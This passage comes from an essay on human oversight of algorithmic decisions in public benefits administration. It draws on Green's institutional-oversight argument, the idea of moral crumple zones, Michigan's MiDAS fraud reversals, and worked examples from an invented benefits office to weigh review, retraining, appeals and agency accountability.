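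An override rate published alone could mislead people. In an earlier example, hurried officers who acted on every suspicion overrode 7.7% of the day's recommendations and left 67 errors. Officers who first checked their suspicions overrode 3% and left 20. The office should also publish the error rate before and after review, the catch rate, typical review times and the dates of model updates. It should report overrides of refusals and of payments separately, because overriding a refusal gives a claimant money and overriding a payment takes it away.

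### Training the model on overrides

Green argues that overrides cannot fix the problems that make people want them, such as an inaccurate or unfair algorithm. An officer who corrects one claim does not stop the software from making the same mistake on the next. The office could feed overrides back into the model to prevent this, but doing so is risky if the office assumes that officers were right.

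If the office retrained the software on a day of the hurried officers' decisions, it would be using worse answers than the software already gives, because those decisions contain 67 errors and the software's original recommendations contained only 50. Training only on that day's overrides would be worse still, because 47 of the 77 were mistakes.

Prejudice can enter the model in the same way. Caputo warns that a model trained on past decisions may encode past biases. Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. A model that learned from those overrides could start recommending harsher treatment for black defendants.

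Correct overrides can also make a model less accurate if it is trained on them. An officer might phone an employer, learn that a payment was a one-off and correctly pay the claim. If the training data includes only the original payslip and the decision to pay, the model may learn to ignore real income in similar files. The office would have to add what the employer said or leave the case out.

After the software was retrained on officers' decisions, officers would probably override it less often, because its recommendations would match their decisions more closely. Managers could easily mistake the lower override rate for a sign of better software, even if the software had only learned to repeat the officers' errors.

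It is safer to use overrides as clues to possible errors. If 12 officers in a month write that the software counted holiday pay, someone can check those files, correct the rule and search for other claimants it affected. The office should retrain the model on cases that reviewers have decided again blind, including a random sample of those where officers agreed with the software, because overrides can't reveal errors that officers missed. It should also keep some of the reviewed cases out of the training data to test each new version on files the model has never seen.

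## Whether responsibility should move from the officer to the agency

An officer's managers control the software she uses, the rules it applies and the size of her caseload. If these cause most of an office's errors, it makes little sense for the law to rely mainly on the officer to prevent them. Green argues that the law should stop doing so.

### Green's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Governments let agencies use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees each decision, which assumes that people can do this.
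2. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do it reliably.
3. The condition therefore makes flawed tools look safe without making them safe, and agencies adopt tools they should have rejected.
4. It also moves the blame for errors from the leaders and vendors who chose the tool to the officers who sign the decisions.

Green concludes that agencies should have to justify a tool before they use it, which he calls institutional oversight.

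The first step describes the rules fairly well. Neither the EU AI Act nor the American memorandum on federal AI clearly requires an agency to show, before a system goes live, that its officers catch errors. EU legislators did not simply assume that oversight would work, however, since they named automation bias in the Act. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the safeguard that American policymakers increasingly choose by default.

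The second step is more open to dispute. Besides the bail judges, Green cites London police who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He acknowledges counterevidence from Allegheny County, where call workers made up for many faulty risk scores. He also relies on an old observation about automation, that organisations buy a machine because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check it. This problem is more serious for forecasts than for benefits claims, which an officer can check against documents.

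The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that people usually oversee software badly under the conditions their employers give them. That claim is still enough to support Green's conclusion. Agencies set the conditions, so they should have to show that the conditions are good enough.

Green's main example for the third step is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing if they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, since a score that may not change any sentence is useless. That seems unfair to the court, because a score can tip a close case without deciding it alone. His better criticism is that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, a list of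 general concerns gave judges no way to tell which scores were wrong.

A promise of human review plausibly makes people less wary of a tool. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. But this doesn't show how many tools agencies would have rejected without that promise, so the third step remains a reasonable suspicion.

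### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the fourth step its name. The term describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

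Green gives an example from policing. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and both the vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

An officer in the invented benefits office could easily end up in the same position. If she signs a wrongful refusal after seven minutes, anyone reading the letter will see her name but not the 49 other files she had that day. Green would not excuse her completely, but he thinks her accountability should depend on whether the agency should have been using the tool at all and whether anyone could reasonably have overseen it. In practice, an office could tie responsibility to control. An officer who had 20 minutes for a file and did not open it should answer for that, but the agency should answer if she had only seven minutes.

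Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how often operators take the blame. Sometimes leaders take it, as when the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal.

### Justifying the tool first

Green's proposal has two stages. In the first, an agency writes a report to justify the tool. Some uses, such as predictive policing, would be banned. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests.

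| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely algorithmic | Human, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Human, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | Human only |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show through experiments that they make better decisions with it. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then testing practitioners. In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

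The Colorado trial of AI-drafted questions shows why the experiment needs a comparison group. Magesh and colleagues point out that the tool would have met the usual criteria for adoption if the trial had not included adjudicators working without it.

One objection is that a person may be owed a human decision even if software would make fewer mistakes. Green partly agrees. He doubts that everyone should have a general right to a human decision, but he accepts the scholar Reuben Binns's argument that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgment. This limits what an agency may automate, but it does not support token review, because an officer who signs a file without reading it has not judged the claim.

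Another objection is that agencies will approve their own tools too easily. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch complain that too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and never ask whether to use AI at all. Public approval is meant to prevent this, but the people who approve a tool need to know enough to question it. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services and found that councils lacked trained staff, agreed measures and clear lines of accountability. Some council staff were also secretly pasting case notes into ChatGPT, and an approval process can't assess tools that nobody submits to it.

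Delay also causes harm. Suppose the invented office's hurried officers make 150 mistakes a day without software, and the software would make 50. Each month of waiting for approval would then lead to about 2,100 avoidable errors. An agency could prevent some of them by testing the tool on past claims during the public review.

Johann Laux, who co-wrote the study of automation bias in the AI Act, starts from the more general idea of "institutionalised distrust". Democracies build checks on officials into their institutions, and these checks are part of why citizens can reasonably trust the officials. Laux wants to design the overseer's job the same way, assuming that overseers may lack ability or have the wrong motives. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on American benefits systems, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) cite this work when they advise agencies not to reward staff for speed.

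The same distrust should extend to managers. In the invented office, the manager who bought the software should not choose which cases the auditors see. This usefully adds to Green's proposal, which puts most of its checks before an agency adopts software, when it knows least about how its officers will behave.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan offers a rigorous test of what staff involvement achieves, because the state later re-examined its own decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify claimants suspected of fraud. Magesh and colleagues say some people faced fines as high as $100,000. The system decided many cases alone, and investigators took over others after it had flagged them.

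The final review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was half as high in the cases investigators handled, but they may not have caused the difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The agency says in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that the staff cases included contact with the claimant. The cases left to the computer may have been those of people who never replied. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a lawsuit alleged the system sent its questions to online accounts where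 claimants did not see them.

The review also left out every suspicion that investigators had dismissed, so it can't show how many errors they caught. Suppose they started with 100 suspicions, 85 of them false, the same error rate as the computer's own findings, and confirmed all 15 true ones. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have confirmed about 12 false suspicions and dismissed the other 73, catching 86% of the errors. But if only 44 of the 100 suspicions were false, the same result would mean that they caught none.

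In most of the reversals, the state still decided that the claimants had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

Even so, the review reversed roughly 9,900 findings that investigators had handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account of 14,454 staff cases, gives the main reason. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. A person might earn $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven. Averaging turns this into $600 a week for all 13 weeks, so the person seems to have worked while claiming benefits.

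The federal labor department later disallowed the practice. An investigator who applied it carefully would have repeated the mistake, even with more time or better training in the software. In another 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator with more time might have done the first time.

The Michigan case therefore supports moving responsibility to the agency, since most of the known errors in staff cases came from a policy that investigators did not set. It is less clearly evidence against algorithms, because clerks averaging wages on paper would have accused the same people, though more slowly. As a remedy, the state has let only trained staff make fraud findings since August 2015, but ending the averaging probably mattered at least as much. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state reassigned the unemployment agency's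 director in January 2017, so at least some of the consequences fell on the person in charge.

### Four options for an overloaded agency

An agency that accepts responsibility still has to decide what to do when it has more cases than its officers can review. It can hire staff, limit the caseload, use AI on fewer cases, automate openly with notice and appeal, or do without the tool.

Suppose again that the software in the invented office recommends 300 refusals a day, 30 of them wrong, and 700 payments, 20 of them wrong. Officers can fully check 360 files.

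| Option | A typical day | Who bears the errors or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hire 36 more officers | 1,000 full checks and almost no errors | Taxpayers, who pay the salaries |
| Limit the caseload to 360 | 360 full checks, with 640 claims left waiting | Claimants in the queue |
| Use AI only on 600 simple claims | Four-minute checks of those, and 12 minutes for each of the other 400 | Claimants with complicated cases |
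| Automate openly | 30 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful payments before any appeals | Refused claimants who don't appeal, and public funds |
| Use no tool | About 150 errors at 7.2 minutes a claim | Claimants and public funds |

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban favour the first option. They want staff numbers to rise with caseloads, and warn agencies to be extremely cautious about adopting AI if they lack people to oversee it. They suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour if reviews run late. This would protect families during a temporary backlog. In the invented office, where the shortage is permanent, paying the 640 waiting claims would mean paying about 186 people a day who were not entitled, and the office would never catch up.

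Using AI on fewer cases helps only if the agency chooses cases where the tool is reliable and its answers are quick to check. Even then, the time saved may not be enough for the remaining cases. Here, officers would get 12 minutes for a complicated claim that needs 20.

Going without the tool is right if the tool is as bad as MiDAS, but it isn't automatically safe, since overstretched staff make many mistakes on their own. Magesh and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 20–40% in the US labor department's workers' compensation system. Unlike 20 people's separate mistakes, though, a software fault can affect everyone in the same situation at once.

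Open automation seems worst for refused claimants, but the office could use it only for payments. Fully checking all 300 recommended refusals would take 6,000 of the officers' 7,200 minutes, and they could check 60 payments in the remaining time. They would correct all 30 wrongful refusals and leave about 18 wrongful payments. Checking 360 files at random would leave 32 errors in total, counting both kinds. If the office also agreed not to reclaim money it had paid by mistake, public funds would bear nearly all of the remaining cost.

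The office could get the same results by having officers sign the other 640 payments unread, but openly automating them would let claimants keep the safeguards that come with an automated decision. The legal limits on automating payments would still apply. If a new rule pushed refusals above 360 a day, some would also go out without a full check.

### The burden of appeals

Michigan's record suggests that appeals will not correct the mistakes if an agency automates refusals as well. Appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. Among the cases that nobody appealed, the state eventually overturned 43,928 findings, or 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

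Poor notice was partly to blame. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not properly notified people accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Better letters would presumably have produced more appeals. But if only 7% of wrongly refused claimants in the invented office appealed and won, appeals would correct about two of the day's 30 wrongful refusals. For appeals to do as well as fully checking 360 random files in advance, 36% of these claimants would have to appeal and win, and they would be without the money while they waited.

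Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe how hard it is to appeal. The letter a claimant receives may be vague or contradictory, and clarifying it can take several visits or hours on the phone. Most claimants can't afford an expert to examine the software, and many have no lawyer. Hearing officers often defer to the algorithm. Long waits add to the harm. Magesh and colleagues report that in 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and that an estimated 7% died before receiving one.

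Appeals can still uncover facts that no reviewer would find in the file. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency notes that hearings often produced new information, and judges changed the agency's decision in 41% of all its cases in the year to September 2016. An office can learn some of these facts earlier by contacting people before it refuses them. If the invented office automated everything else, its officers would have 24 minutes to phone each of the 300 people it was about to refuse. They could state the income figure the software had used and ask whether it was right. Claimants would then not have to start the dispute themselves, though the office would need another procedure for people who don't answer.

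A fair system of open automation would also keep paying existing claimants while they appealed, and regularly audit refusals that nobody had challenged. Otherwise a wrongful refusal that goes unappealed saves the agency money, so managers have little reason to look for it.

### Oversight from planning to retirement

Recent proposals extend oversight beyond the decision itself. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want people involved from the first discussion of whether a programme has a problem AI could solve, through procurement, testing and launch, to the system's retirement. They name three groups: people who seek or receive benefits and their advocates, the staff who use the tool, and its developers.

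Claimants would have formal powers under this plan, at least to obtain information from the agency and its contractors. The usual 30 days for public comment may be too short when a system took years to build. The agency should pay people for taking part and not count that pay against their benefits, because people who would lose a day's wages or part of their benefit by taking part will mostly stay away.

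After launch, senior staff would be responsible for faults that recur across many cases. If a tool regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, someone with authority should correct the tool so that caseworkers don't have to adjust every assessment. A sudden fall in overrides should also prompt an investigation. Caputo would go further and require a new legal process when an agency changes its model so much that it effectively amends the rule the system applies.

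Retiring a system may be the hardest stage. Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but did not announce a contractor to replace MiDAS until November 2022. A year later, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said it was still hampered by its inability to change its systems quickly. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies always be able to return to a process run by people. An office that has matched its staffing to its software can't easily do this. If the invented office switched off its system, its 20 officers could properly decide 360 of the day's 1,000 claims.
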